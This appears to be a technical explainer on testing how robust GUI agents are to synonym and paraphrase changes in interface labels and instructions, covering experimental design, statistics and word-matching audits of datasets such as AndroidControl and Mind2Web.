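# Robustness of GUI agents to paraphrased interface labels and synonym substitution

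## Labels, instructions and how an agent connects them

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by clicking and typing in a graphical interface, which consists of the windows, menus and buttons of ordinary software. The user gives it a request in everyday language. Labels are the words the software shows on or beside its controls, such as "Save" on a button or "Email" next to a field, and they may not match the words in the request. An agent is robust to such differences if its results stay the same when the wording changes without a change in meaning.

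A user selects a PDF in a file manager and asks an agent to "delete this file". The toolbar has four buttons: Share, Rename, Move and Delete. In a second version of the program, the Delete button is relabeled "Remove" and nothing else changes. Most people would probably still click it without pausing. Whether an agent does so depends on several steps, and the new label can cause errors at more than one of them.

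### From request to click

The agent first receives the state of the screen as a screenshot, a text description, or both. The text description is usually the accessibility tree, a structured list of the screen's controls that exists mainly for screen readers. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, gives the tree's contents as control names, bounding boxes and interactable states. For the toolbar, one entry would record a button, the name "Delete", a rectangle on the screen and that the button is active. That name is the control's accessible name, which can differ from the visible label.

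Next the agent reads the labels, from the pixels or from the tree, and decides which control serves the goal. It then has to locate that control, giving either a pair of coordinates or the number of an entry in the tree. Finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. The agent then clicks and looks at the screen again. *Tactile* (2026), a design for computer-using agents, names this cycle observe, ground, act, verify. In the verify stage, the system checks the screen for a changed state, new text, a dialog or an altered list. If the evidence is weak, the system records that and does not treat the step as confirmed. Labels matter at this stage too, because if a dialog now reads "Remove 1 item?", the agent must decide again whether removing is what the user wanted.

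Developers differ on which channel to use. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) sees only screenshots and acts through pixel coordinates. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science work, supports screenshots alone but uses screenshots plus the tree in its main experiments to improve grounding. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same 2,910 short web tasks both ways and found that the effect varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with the screenshot and the tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot only. The larger GPT-5.4 completed 81.5% with both and 83.8% with the screenshot only. These gaps do not measure reading alone, because the agents with the tree also acted by naming an element, while the others had to give its coordinates.

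A control's visible label and its name in the accessibility tree can differ. A designer may change a button's visible text from "Delete" to "Remove" but leave its accessible name as "Delete". An agent that reads the tree still finds the old word, so a test that counts this as a changed label overstates the change. A control may also have no name in the tree. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the top one million websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, such as images without alternative text or form fields without labels, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. The paper uses this to argue for agents that work from pixels.

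### Planner and grounding model

Many agents divide the work between two models. A planner decides what to do, and a grounding model finds where to do it. *Co-EPG* (2025) has a compact definition. At each step the planner π takes the current observation *o*, the user's task *Q* and the history *h*, and the grounding model φ takes the planner's text and the screenshot:

π(*o*, *Q*, *h*) → a written plan *p*, an action type and an action value

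φ(*p*, screenshot) → the coordinates of the target

For the file manager, *p* might be "click the Delete button in the toolbar" and the action type "click". The action value holds input such as text to type, so it is empty here.

The usual argument for the split is that the two jobs call for different training. Grounding needs spatial precision, which a model can learn well from worked examples. Planning needs open-ended reasoning and adaptation, and *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), which covers an agent for iPhone apps, favors reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for this. The split is also practical because the two models can run on different hardware. *GoClick* (2026) puts a large planner on a cloud server and a small grounding model on the phone. The small model does no free-form reasoning, so it depends on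 the planner for an accurate description of the target.

*Q*, the user's request, does not appear in the second line of the definition, so the grounding model receives the planner's instruction instead. The effect of a changed label therefore depends on how the planner words that instruction. Suppose the planner reads "delete this file", sees a button marked "Remove" and writes "click the Remove button". The grounding model then has a phrase that matches the label word for word. A less careful planner might write "click the Delete button" because that is what such buttons are usually called. The grounding model then has to match "Delete" to "Remove" itself, with less context than the planner had.

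In a study with a different aim, Gou and colleagues tested their grounding model, UGround, on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of 1,272 single-step instructions. People wrote the instructions, mostly as descriptions of function, such as "close" for the X that closes a window. UGround's accuracy rose from 73.3% with these instructions to 81.4% when the planner, OpenAI's GPT-4o, looked at each example and wrote its own description of the target. For controls that carry text, the gain was between 8 and 11 points on phones, desktops and the web. These gains would be expected if the planner were replacing the user's words with those on the screen, but they don't prove it, because the planner's descriptions could also mention position and appearance, and nobody tested these factors separately.

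UGround-V1-7B, a later version of the model built on a newer base, however, did worse with the planner's instructions (84.0%) than with the human ones (86.3%). Most of the loss came from icons on web pages. A better grounding model presumably gains less from the planner's rewording but is still affected by the planner's mistakes. Gou and colleagues sampled 60 failures from each of several test sets and found that planning errors were the most common kind. Most often, the planner had written a good description of the wrong control.

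The planner also phrases its requests in varied ways, as Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *BiGrounder*, where they train a grounding model to cope with many descriptions of one control. A grounding model can therefore receive new wording even when the user's instruction and the software's labels stay the same.

A score for a grounding model alone therefore measures something different from a score for a whole agent. If the planner always quotes the label on the screen, the agent may work even with a grounding model that fails to connect "delete this file" with "Remove". An agent may also succeed in the altered file manager entirely because of its planner.

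### Four kinds of wording change

Studies of "wording" vary quite different things. The file manager is enough to show them.

| Change | Request | Button reads | What the button does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "delete this file" | "Delete" | Deletes the file |
| Label substitution | "delete this file" | "Remove" | Deletes the file |
| Instruction rewording | "get rid of this file" | "Delete" | Deletes the file |
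| Translation | "delete this file" | "Löschen" | Deletes the file |
| Misleading label | "delete this file" | "Delete" | Only takes the file off a list of recent items |

Label substitution replaces a label with a synonym or paraphrase while the control keeps its function. Instruction rewording changes the request and leaves the screen alone. Both can create the same mismatch between the words in the request and those on the label, but evidence about one may not apply to the other because an agent could handle either change and still struggle with the other. After instruction rewording, the agent still sees a screen that may be identical to one in its training data, whereas label substitution makes the screen slightly unfamiliar.

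Translation usually replaces every label at once. It also changes the length of words, which can shift the layout, and tests the agent's knowledge of a second language. Failure on a German screen is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fail on English synonyms.

A misleading label differs from the rest because the wording stays the same while the function changes. An agent that follows the wording will go wrong, and a careful person quite possibly will too, unless something else on the screen reveals the change. The right response may be to stop and ask.

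The distinction between a substituted label and a misleading one is less clear than the table suggests, as "Delete" and "Remove" show. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *remove vs delete*, the documentation guide of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, reserves "delete" for permanent actions and "remove" for things that the user could add back, such as an applet on a panel. The case discussed in the thread, an account whose details the user could type in again, is not clear-cut, according to the same reply. Commercial software is inconsistent too. In *UI copy*, Zlatkus describes a "Remove" option in Google Docs with a trash can beside it, so the word and the icon followed different conventions. An agent that hesitates before "Remove" may therefore have understood the interface well. In the file manager above, the two words are synonyms only because the example stipulates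 that both buttons do the same thing.

### Why the words differ in the first place

Some of the variation comes from software makers. A redesign can rename a button, as when Twitter became X and "Tweet" became "Post". Rival products also use different words for the same thing, so deleted files go to the Recycle Bin in Windows and to the Trash on a Mac. Labels vary by region too, with "cart" used in American shops and "basket" in British ones. Translators must pick one of several acceptable words, so the German versions of two programs can have different labels even where the English labels are the same.

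Most of the problem, though, probably comes from the user's side. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects and actions in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. They calculated that if a system accepted only its designer's favourite word, users' first attempts would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range across the domains as 0.07 to 0.18 and lists words people might try when they want to get rid of a file: remove, delete, erase, kill, omit, destroy, lose, change, trash.

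One of the domains, text editing, is close to the running example. Forty-eight secretarial and high-school students saw text that an author had marked for correction and wrote instructions for a typist. They preferred "omit" for deletions, and hardly anybody wrote "delete", the term in the editor that the researchers' colleagues used. When the same kind of correction came up twice, a student used the same main verb only 34% of the time.

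Brennan reports that in the 1987 results, even listing 20 synonyms for a single command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. Matches could also mislead. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. A shared word is therefore weak evidence of a shared meaning, which is a problem for any agent that relies on shared words.

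Applying these figures to GUI agents requires care, because the people in the experiments had to come up with a word themselves. An agent has the much easier job of recognising a word already on the screen, with an icon and neighbouring buttons to help. The figures do estimate how often a request and a label will differ when the user has not looked at the label.

Users who know the software will differ less from its wording, because people pick up a system's words. In Brennan's experiments, a simulated database answered a question about somebody's "college" with a sentence about her "school". Users then switched to the system's word at the next opportunity 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. If the system first asked whether by "college" they meant "school", the rates were 94% and 88%. So a regular user of the file manager will tend to say "delete" because that is the button's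 label. If a redesign changes the label to "Remove", the mismatch is likely to affect these users in particular, since they will go on saying "delete" to their agent for a while.

### Two explanations of a correct click

An agent that clicks the right button in the original file manager may have some grasp of what the button does. If it has learned that this button gets rid of the selected file, it would also find it under "Discard" or a bare picture of a bin. Alternatively, the agent may be matching surface features. One form of this is word matching, which means choosing a control because its label shares words with the instruction. The agent might also choose a button because delete buttons tend to sit at that end of a toolbar, or because the whole screen resembles many others in the training data. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, lean towards surface matching as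 the explanation, with agents relying on shape, position and colour.

UGround's training data gives some reason to think the model may rely on word matching. Gou and colleagues built most of its ten million training examples from web pages, and about 44% of the element descriptions in this main collection drew on the text inside the control itself. The model can solve those examples by finding the string on the screen. The other descriptions came from titles, alternative text, accessibility labels and the output of another model, so training also gave the model a chance to learn more than string matching, but only testing can show how much it did.

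Both explanations predict the same click on the original screen, so that screen cannot separate them. The "Remove" screen separates them better, but only partly. The button is still last in the toolbar, and if it has a bin icon, an agent that knows only layouts and pictures will pass. Failure is also ambiguous, since the agent may have misread small text, or its planner may have avoided the button because "Remove" could mean something milder.

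A language model has seen "remove" and "delete" in similar sentences many times, so it could have learned that the words go together while knowing almost nothing about what either button does to a file. Such an agent would handle every common synonym pair, and a tester who tried only those pairs would conclude that it understood the labels. Better tests would use rarer paraphrases, such as "Take out of this folder for good", or a misleading label where the rest of the screen shows the true function. Real agents very likely do some of both, matching familiar words and working out the function of unfamiliar ones. An agent that understands function should also handle labels that nobody has tested, whereas matching will work only when the words and layouts are familiar.

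## What a fair test of label substitution needs

The simplest test is to run an agent on a file manager, change "Delete" to "Remove" and run it again. If the agent fails more often after the change, the new word may be the cause. But "Remove" might mean something milder in that program, the new text might have shifted the button, or the agent might have failed anyway, since agents often get different results on identical attempts. A tester has to rule these out before blaming the wording.

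### Choosing the synonym

A new label should lead people to expect the same function as the old one, and it should not fit any other control on the screen. It should also take up about the same space, so that the layout does not change. "Remove" has six letters, like "Delete", so it takes up about the same space. In the toolbar with Share, Rename, Move and Delete, most other replacements for "Delete" have some flaw.

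| Candidate for "Delete" | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Archive" | Suggests that the program keeps the file |
| "Clear" | Could mean emptying the file or canceling the selection |
| "Take out" | Also describes what the Move button does |
| "Move to recycle bin" | Repeats the word on the Move button and is about three times as long |
| "Remove" | Works only if the screen has no list, such as recent files, that the word could refer to |

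If a test relabels "Delete" as "Archive", an agent told to delete a file would be right to avoid it, but the test would count that as a failure.

Expert review catches some of these problems. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the commands that agents type in 16 test environments. Several reviewers independently checked that each new name had the same intent, made the action neither easier nor harder, and was consistent with the other names in its environment. The team kept only the pairs on which the reviewers agreed. The final list still replaces "flush" with "rinse" and "open" with "unseal", although many drawers that people open were never sealed. In one environment, "inspect" replaced "look at" and so was unavailable for "examine", which became "analyze", a word that suggests more than looking.

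Reviewers who see both words together know what the new one should mean, so they probably overestimate how well it conveys that meaning to someone who sees it alone. The agents in that experiment also received a description of every command, which buttons usually lack, and these descriptions should have made weak pairs less harmful.

A better check uses people who have never seen the original screen. The tester asks one group what they would click to delete the file, and another what would happen to the file if they clicked "Remove". The label passes if nearly everybody picks the right button and describes the same result. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds 42 kinds of disturbance to websites and phone apps, included part of this check. People first carried out a sample of the altered tasks and finished all of them within the ten steps that the agents would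 get. This shows that the tasks were still possible, but not that people would take an altered control to mean the same as before. Human results are also useful for comparison. If one person in ten picks the wrong button after the change, a similar loss in an agent doesn't show a weakness specific to agents.

Rewording the request needs the same care. Shi and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that had to refer to exactly the same control at the same level of detail. "Get rid of this file" would pass, but "get rid of this file with the last button" would not, because it adds a position. Their prompt also asked for changes in sentence structure and perspective. This gives a realistic variety of requests, but when a paraphrase changes several things at once, the tester can't tell which change caused a failure.

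A useful baseline is a simple program that picks the label sharing the most words with the request. Chen and Jacucci (2026), in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding*, recommend reporting such a baseline, along with separate results for each type of label, because recovering a visible label can be mistaken for understanding. The baseline also shows whether a label substitution has removed the word-matching shortcut. If the button changes from "Delete file" to "Remove file" and the request is "delete this file", the program can still match on "file", so the shortcut remains.

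### Changing the visible label and the accessible name

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after their developers modify them, has a rule that each test change should alter exactly one component, so that the tester can trace a failure to it. A label test should follow the same rule, but a web button's accessible name normally comes from its visible text, so editing the text changes both. A tester can separate them with the aria-label attribute, which sets the accessible name directly. This gives four versions of the file manager: the original, one with only the visible label changed, one with only the accessible name changed, and one with both changed.

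An agent that works only from screenshots should do equally well whether or not the accessible name has changed. If it doesn't, something else differs between the versions, and the tester should find out what. For an agent that uses both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, the versions with a single change show which one it relies on. Only the version with both changes shows how well it does when the old word appears in neither.

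Different agents can receive the same altered page in different forms. Of the seven agents in *RealGUINoise*, two received only the screen, one received no image, and four received an image plus some form of extracted text or interface data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues accept this variation because they want to evaluate complete systems. In a test of labels, however, an average over such a group would combine agents that saw the new word with agents that may not have. The tester should save the exact image and text that each agent received.

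A fair test also has to control for layout, because a longer label can push its neighbors aside or shrink to fit. Wang and colleagues found that zooming a web page out to 70% lowered the accuracy of three grounding models by 3 to 8 points, although no word had changed. Fixing the button's width prevents some of these layout changes. If the target still moves, the tester has to measure its rectangle again, as Wang and colleagues did after each change, or a correct click will count as a miss. They also dropped a test item from every version of the screen if any version failed a manual check, so every version was tested on the same items. OpenApps, a set of small applications with configurable text and appearance, makes such versions easier to produce.

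### Crossing two requests with two labels

Even with a good synonym and a stable layout, accuracy can drop for two reasons. The agent may have trouble because the request and the label no longer share a word, or because the label "Remove" is itself difficult for it, perhaps because it has seen few toolbars with that button. To separate these explanations, the tester also uses the synonym in the request. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

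| Request | Button reads "Delete" | Button reads "Remove" |
|---|---|---|
| "delete this file" | 90 | 78 |
| "remove this file" | 80 | 88 |

A tester with only the top row would report that the new label cost 12 points. The bottom row shows that the agent handles a "Remove" button almost as well as the original when the request also uses the word "remove". The cost of mismatched words is the average of the two cells where the words match, minus the average of the two where they don't:

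(90 + 88 − 78 − 80) / 2 = 10 points

The cost of the new label itself is the average of the "Delete" column minus the average of the "Remove" column:

(90 + 80 − 78 − 88) / 2 = 2 points

Together these make up the 12 points. The same calculation for the two rows gives 84 for each request, so the new request causes no drop by itself.

If an agent relies on word matching, its performance should drop sharply when the instruction and label use different words, but little or not at all because of the new label itself. An agent that cannot read the new button, or finds it unfamiliar, should show the reverse. If both drops are near zero, the tester should repeat the design with rarer phrases, because the agent may already know that this common pair of words are synonyms.

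The two averages can hide a lopsided result. Suppose the agent had scored 90 instead of 80 when asked to remove a file with the "Delete" button. The averages would then be 5 points for mismatched words and 7 for the new label, but the result is better described as one combination, a request to delete with a "Remove" button, causing nearly all the trouble. This is plausible because an agent may treat "Remove" as too weak when asked to delete a file, yet accept "Delete" when asked to remove one. Studies should therefore publish all four scores.

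If the agent has a separate planner, the tester also needs to save the planner's instructions to check whether the mismatch reached the grounding model.

### Counting gains and losses

In another invented test, the agent attempts each of 400 items once with the original label and once with the substitute. It gets 360 right with the original and 336 with the substitute, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Comparing the results item by item shows that 40 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.

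The flip rate is the share of paired items whose result changes in either direction, here (40 + 16) / 400 = 14%. The net loss is (40 − 16) / 400 = 6 points. McNemar's test shows whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 344 items with unchanged results and computes

(40 − 16)² / (40 + 16) = 576 / 56 = 10.3

If the wording made no difference, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 10.3 or more about 0.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 9.4 here. When fewer than 25 items change, they calculate the exact probability instead.

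The totals, 360 and 336, could come from very different behavior. The agent could have lost 24 items and gained none, which gives a flip rate of 6% and a statistic of 24. A developer could then check those 24 items for a common cause. Or the agent could have lost 64 items and gained all 40 that it had previously missed, which gives a flip rate of 26% and a statistic of only 5.5. In this second case, the evidence of harm would be weaker, but the agent would be much less predictable.

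Wang and colleagues shuffled the buttons and changed the styling of web pages without rewording anything. Of 4,680 paired results, 378 got worse and 320 got better, so about one in seven changed. These changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of about 1 point, and only one of 12 separate McNemar tests was significant.

Wang and colleagues' data also show why pooling is risky. Putting all the gains and losses into one McNemar calculation gives a statistic of 4.8, which looks significant. But the 4,680 results come from the same 390 test steps, which three models attempted with two kinds of instruction, with and without written reasoning. McNemar's test assumes independent items, so testing the 12 combinations separately, as Wang and colleagues did, was safer. A label test can have the same problem if its 400 items use only ten synonym pairs. One poor pair could then cause most of the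 losses, and the tester would see this only by reporting each pair separately.

Smaller effects take more items to detect. At a flip rate of 14%, a test needs around 300 items for an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 6 points, and about 2,700 for a loss of 2 points.

### Running the same test again

To interpret a flip rate of 14%, a tester needs to know how many results change when the labels stay the same. The best evidence comes from coding agents. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two set-ups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between success and failure. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from their output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding set-ups ten times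 on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not help there either, because hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests can still alter the output, and a small early difference can lead to a different solution.

GUI agents also vary a lot from run to run. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests them on business software, three runs of the same model scored between 0 and 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time.

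A fair test needs the agent to attempt the original, unchanged items a second time. If 11% of results flip between success and failure in that rerun and 14% flip with the new label, most of the flips with the new label are probably ordinary variation between runs. The net loss in successes is less sensitive to this variation because random flips should go both ways.

Random changes between runs don't cancel out if the tester, to focus on wording, keeps only the items that the agent solved on the first run. Suppose an agent solves 360 of 400 items, then on a rerun with the same labels fails 22 of those and solves 22 that it had failed before. Its accuracy on all 400 items is unchanged. But on the 360 items it appears to be 6 points worse, because it had already solved all of them and could only lose some.

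A significance test on two single runs does not replace the rerun. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 2018 work by Reimers and Gurevych in which up to 26% of comparisons between two identical systems looked significant, when 5% would be expected. In a GUI test, a slow server or an unannounced model update could similarly skew a whole run. Alternating between original and altered items in one session gives some protection, since both versions then run under the same conditions.

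When each task is run several times, the measured effect of a new label depends on how the runs are combined into a score. *RealGUINoise* counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. If a new label cuts the chance of success on each run from 80% to 60%, and the runs are independent, this score falls only from 99% to 94%, while the share of tasks solved in all three runs falls from 51% to 22%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test for tasks that an agent always solves. They also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and so detects smaller changes, such as a drop from three successes in three runs to two.

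They also tried cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs on the usual desktop, but 55.7% when two of the three runs used an altered desktop. The drop was significant for Claude, smaller and not significant for GPT-5, and almost absent for a third model, Kimi 2.5. For some agents, then, changing anything on the screen lowers the score, and a test of labels should subtract that drop before drawing conclusions about words.

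### Nonsense labels and exchanged labels

Another control replaces "Delete" with a made-up word such as "Blicket". If the agent still clicks the button as often as before, it evidently did not need the label, so its success with "Remove" is not evidence that it understands synonyms. It may have used the icon or the position, or ruled out Share, Rename and Move as plainly wrong. Giving two of the buttons made-up labels makes elimination harder.

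*AgentAssay* favors realistic changes over arbitrary ones, which it considers less informative. Realistic changes are useful for estimating how often an agent will fail in everyday use, but nonsense labels can show how far it gets without a meaningful word. This works only if the agent can't find the meaning elsewhere. In one condition, Gu and colleagues used command names such as "z1" and "z2" but kept the descriptions of what each command did, so their agents could still look up the meaning. On a screen, a tooltip or accessible name that still reads "Delete" would create the same problem.

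For the last control, the tester swaps the positions of the "Rename" and "Delete" buttons, moving each function with its label so that both labels stay accurate. When asked to delete a file, an agent that reads the labels will click "Delete" in its new position, while an agent that relies on position will click where "Delete" used to be and rename the file. The toolbar should have no icons in this run. A separate run can leave the bin icon in its old place to test whether the agent follows the label or the icon, although neither choice is then clearly correct.

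| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The synonym changes about as many results as an unchanged rerun, with no net loss | No measurable effect of this synonym |
| Neither the synonym nor the nonsense label costs much | The agent uses the icon, the position or elimination |
| The synonym costs little, the nonsense label a lot | The agent uses the meaning of the label, or has learned this pair of words |
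| Both cost a lot, but the synonym costs little when the request uses it too | Word matching |
| The synonym costs a lot even when the request uses it too | Trouble with the new label itself, such as misreading or unfamiliarity |
| After the exchange, the agent clicks the old place | Reliance on position |

Results will often fall between these rows. For example, an agent might rely on position for familiar toolbars and on labels elsewhere, so a tester should run the controls on several kinds of screen.

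### Finding the step that failed

When an agent fails on "Remove" but not on "Delete", four questions can narrow down the cause. First, the tester marks the button on a screenshot and asks the model to transcribe its label. Second, the tester asks what would happen to the selected file if a user clicked the button. Third, the tester removes the mark, gives the original request and asks which control the model would choose. Fourth, the tester names the correct control and asks the model to point to it. The earliest wrong answer suggests whether the problem lies in reading the label, understanding it, choosing a control or locating it.

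A wrong click alone does not show whether a model chose the wrong control or failed to locate the right one. Two examples from Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference. In the first, the model was told to click "Notifications" and correctly described the item as sitting between two others in the sidebar, but it gave coordinates somewhere else. In the second, the model was told to click "Egypt" and chose the wrong control because it decided that it needed the arrow beside the word.

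The tester should ask each question in a fresh session, because a model that has just explained what "Remove" does is more likely to choose that button, and the failure may disappear. The order of the options can also matter. Gu and colleagues offered agents the old and new command names together in both orders and averaged the results, and the same precaution makes sense when asking which control to choose. The tester should also ask the same questions about items the agent got right. If the model describes "Remove" as reversible just as often on those items, that belief probably does not explain the failures.

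The method suits planners and general-purpose models better than pure grounding models. GTA1, one of the models in the study by Wang and colleagues, learned to answer only with coordinates, so its replies to the first three questions might not be informative. The tester can change the input to such a model instead. If enlarging the button fixes the error, the text was probably too small to read. If quoting the new label word for word in the instruction fixes it, the mismatch between the instruction and the label probably caused the error.

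*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) instead sorts its test items by the ability they require, such as matching text, recognizing elements or knowing the layout. This shows which kinds of item are hard for a model, but not at which step a particular click went wrong. Testers can work through the four questions by hand or use an automated diagnosis agent.

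### Scoring the result

The file manager probably offers several ways to delete a file: the toolbar button, the right-click menu, and the Delete key. An agent that sees "Remove" but presses the Delete key has still completed the task. A score based on clicks inside the button's rectangle would count this as a failure and make the new label look more harmful than it is. It is better to check the program's state afterward, to confirm that the chosen file is gone and the others are still there. If the test is a single click, the tester can list every acceptable control in advance.

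A fair test should still record the steps the agent takes. An agent that switches to a keyboard shortcut may have been unsure about the new label, and the next program might have no shortcut. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared the successful runs in *RealGUINoise* with successful runs of the undisturbed tasks. On average, turning one sequence of steps into the other took 0.81 edits for every step of the undisturbed run. Some of that difference would presumably also appear between two undisturbed runs.

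Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes matter more in paired tests than in ordinary ones. The judge in *RealGUINoise* agreed with people on 94.44% of task-success verdicts, which is good by the usual standards. If a judge got 5.56% of verdicts wrong at random, about one pair in ten would contain exactly one wrong verdict, which would create a false flip or hide a real one. In the invented test with 400 items, these errors could account for much of the flip rate.

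A judge also needs a rule about synonyms. In *UI-Oceanus*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict the effects of actions in WeChat mini-programs, which are small apps inside the Chinese messaging service. In one test, a model saw the screen before and after an action and had to describe the action in words. A judge then compared the description with the real action. Its instructions required the same screen element and the same type of action, but accepted synonyms such as "Submit" and "Confirm".

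The rule is sensible for that purpose, because a model that describes a click on the "Submit" button as a click on "Confirm" has understood the action, and exact word matching would mark it wrong. In a test of label substitution, the same leniency can hide the errors the test is meant to detect. A form might have a "Confirm" button that checks an address and a "Submit" button that sends the order. Requiring the answer to refer to the same element should catch a mix-up between them, but when the answer is only a phrase, the judge has to work out which button it refers to. This is itself a grounding task involving a synonym, and the judge may have the same weakness as the agent.

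How strictly to score an answer depends on the task. If the model has to transcribe a label, only the exact word should count, and answering "Confirm" for "Submit" is a reading error. If it has to explain what the button does, any accurate paraphrase should count. If it has to click, the tester can check whether the coordinates fall inside an acceptable control's rectangle, without using a judge.

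## Audits of how often matching words is enough

A word-matching baseline finds the "Delete" button when the user says "delete this file". Chen and Jacucci measured how common such cases are in three datasets of people using phone apps and websites. Their results show how often shared words are enough to find a control, but only indirectly how much worse an agent would perform if the words changed, because they did not relabel anything.

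### Ranking the controls on one screen

Each item is one recorded step, with an instruction, the controls on the screen, and the control the person used. Chen and Jacucci represented each control by its visible text and its accessible name, which Android calls a content description. For controls with neither, they used the resource ID (a programmer's internal name for the control) or the control's type. Each method in the comparison ranks the controls by how well their text fits the instruction.

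Recall at 1 is the share of steps on which the right control ranks first, and recall at 5 is the share on which it ranks in the top five. If the right control ranks first on two steps, third on another and twelfth on a fourth, recall at 1 is 0.5 and recall at 5 is 0.75.

The main word-matching method is BM25, a standard formula from search engines. It adds up points for each word that the instruction shares with a control's text. In a common version, with the settings that Chen and Jacucci used, a word that occurs once in a label earns

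ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)) × 2.5 / (1 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × *L*/*A*))

Here *N* is the number of controls on the screen, *n* is the number whose text contains the word, *L* is the length of this label in words and *A* is the average label length. Rare words score higher, and words in long labels score slightly lower. Suppose the file manager has a menu with five entries and the user asks to "delete this file".

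| Menu entry | Shared words | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete file" | delete, file | 1.73 |
| "Move file" | file | 0.48 |
| "New file" | file | 0.48 |
| "Share" | none | 0 |
| "Rename" | none | 0 |

If "Delete file" becomes "Remove file", three entries tie at 0.48 and the choice among them is arbitrary. If it becomes just "Remove", it scores zero and ranks behind "Move file" and "New file". A second, simpler word-matching method, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined.

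Chen and Jacucci compared these methods with five sentence encoders, ranging from 22 million to 600 million parameters. A sentence encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings, such as "Delete" and "Remove", should get similar lists even if they share no words. Researchers increasingly use this similarity as evidence that an instruction and a control match in meaning, and the audit checked that practice.

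### Step instructions and whole tasks

The largest of the three datasets is AndroidControl, described in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). It has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps, and every step has its own instruction, such as "set the hours to 6". MoTIF also covers mobile apps (*A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility*, Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2022), while *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers websites. Chen and Jacucci used the description of the whole task as the instruction for MoTIF and Mind2Web, and for Mind2Web they added the actions taken so far.

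| Dataset | Instruction | Steps | Chance | BM25 | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | The next step | 32,646 | 0.022 | 0.557 | 0.520 |
| MoTIF | The whole task | 4,724 | 0.022 | 0.224 | 0.216 |
| Mind2Web | The whole task and earlier actions | 5,941 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The scores are recall at 1. The AndroidControl and MoTIF rows include only targets with visible text or an accessible name. BM25 significantly outperformed all five encoders on AndroidControl, and no encoder was significantly better than BM25 on the other two datasets. The encoders often ranked the right control high but not first. On AndroidControl, the best encoder had it in the top ten on 78.5% of steps, against 74.2% for BM25.

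Matching words was enough on more than half of the AndroidControl steps, but on fewer than a quarter in MoTIF and about one in 25 in Mind2Web. The drop from AndroidControl to MoTIF probably comes from how people wrote the instructions. Crowded screens can't explain it, since chance accuracy is the same on both. For AndroidControl, Li and colleagues had annotators type a short description of each action just before doing it, as if telling somebody else what to do. The annotators could see the button, so they tended to use its label. The people in the 1987 vocabulary study, who rarely agreed on a word, had no label in front of them.

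Mind2Web is at the other extreme. Deng and colleagues asked for goals rather than step-by-step directions, so a task might be to find tomorrow's weather in New York, with no mention of a location field or a search button. The pages also average over 1,000 elements. The items are still solvable, since their language model, trained on the dataset, picked the right element on 42% to 55% of steps, depending on how unfamiliar the task or website was.

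In an agent with a separate planner, the planner starts from tasks like those in Mind2Web, while the grounding model receives instructions like those in AndroidControl. The grounding model can therefore succeed by matching words much more often than the planner can.

Two steps from AndroidControl show where each kind of method does better. In the first, the instruction named the DELETE button on an alarm screen. BM25 ranked that button first, but three of the encoders ranked it 11th or 21st, behind other controls related to alarms and times. In the second, the instruction asked for the app's preferences or options, but the button was labeled SETTINGS. BM25 ranked it 145th, while two encoders ranked it first. This second step is close to a natural label substitution and shows that even a small encoder can connect some synonyms. Across AndroidControl, the encoders found 14% to 16% of the targets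 that BM25 missed.

Chen and Jacucci say that a shared label is often a valid way to find a target such as the DELETE button, and a person would use it too. But they object to counting such a success as evidence that a method has worked out what the control does.

### Controls without readable text

The results depend heavily on what text the target has. Chen and Jacucci broke down all 58,078 AndroidControl steps with a target on the screen, including those the main result leaves out.

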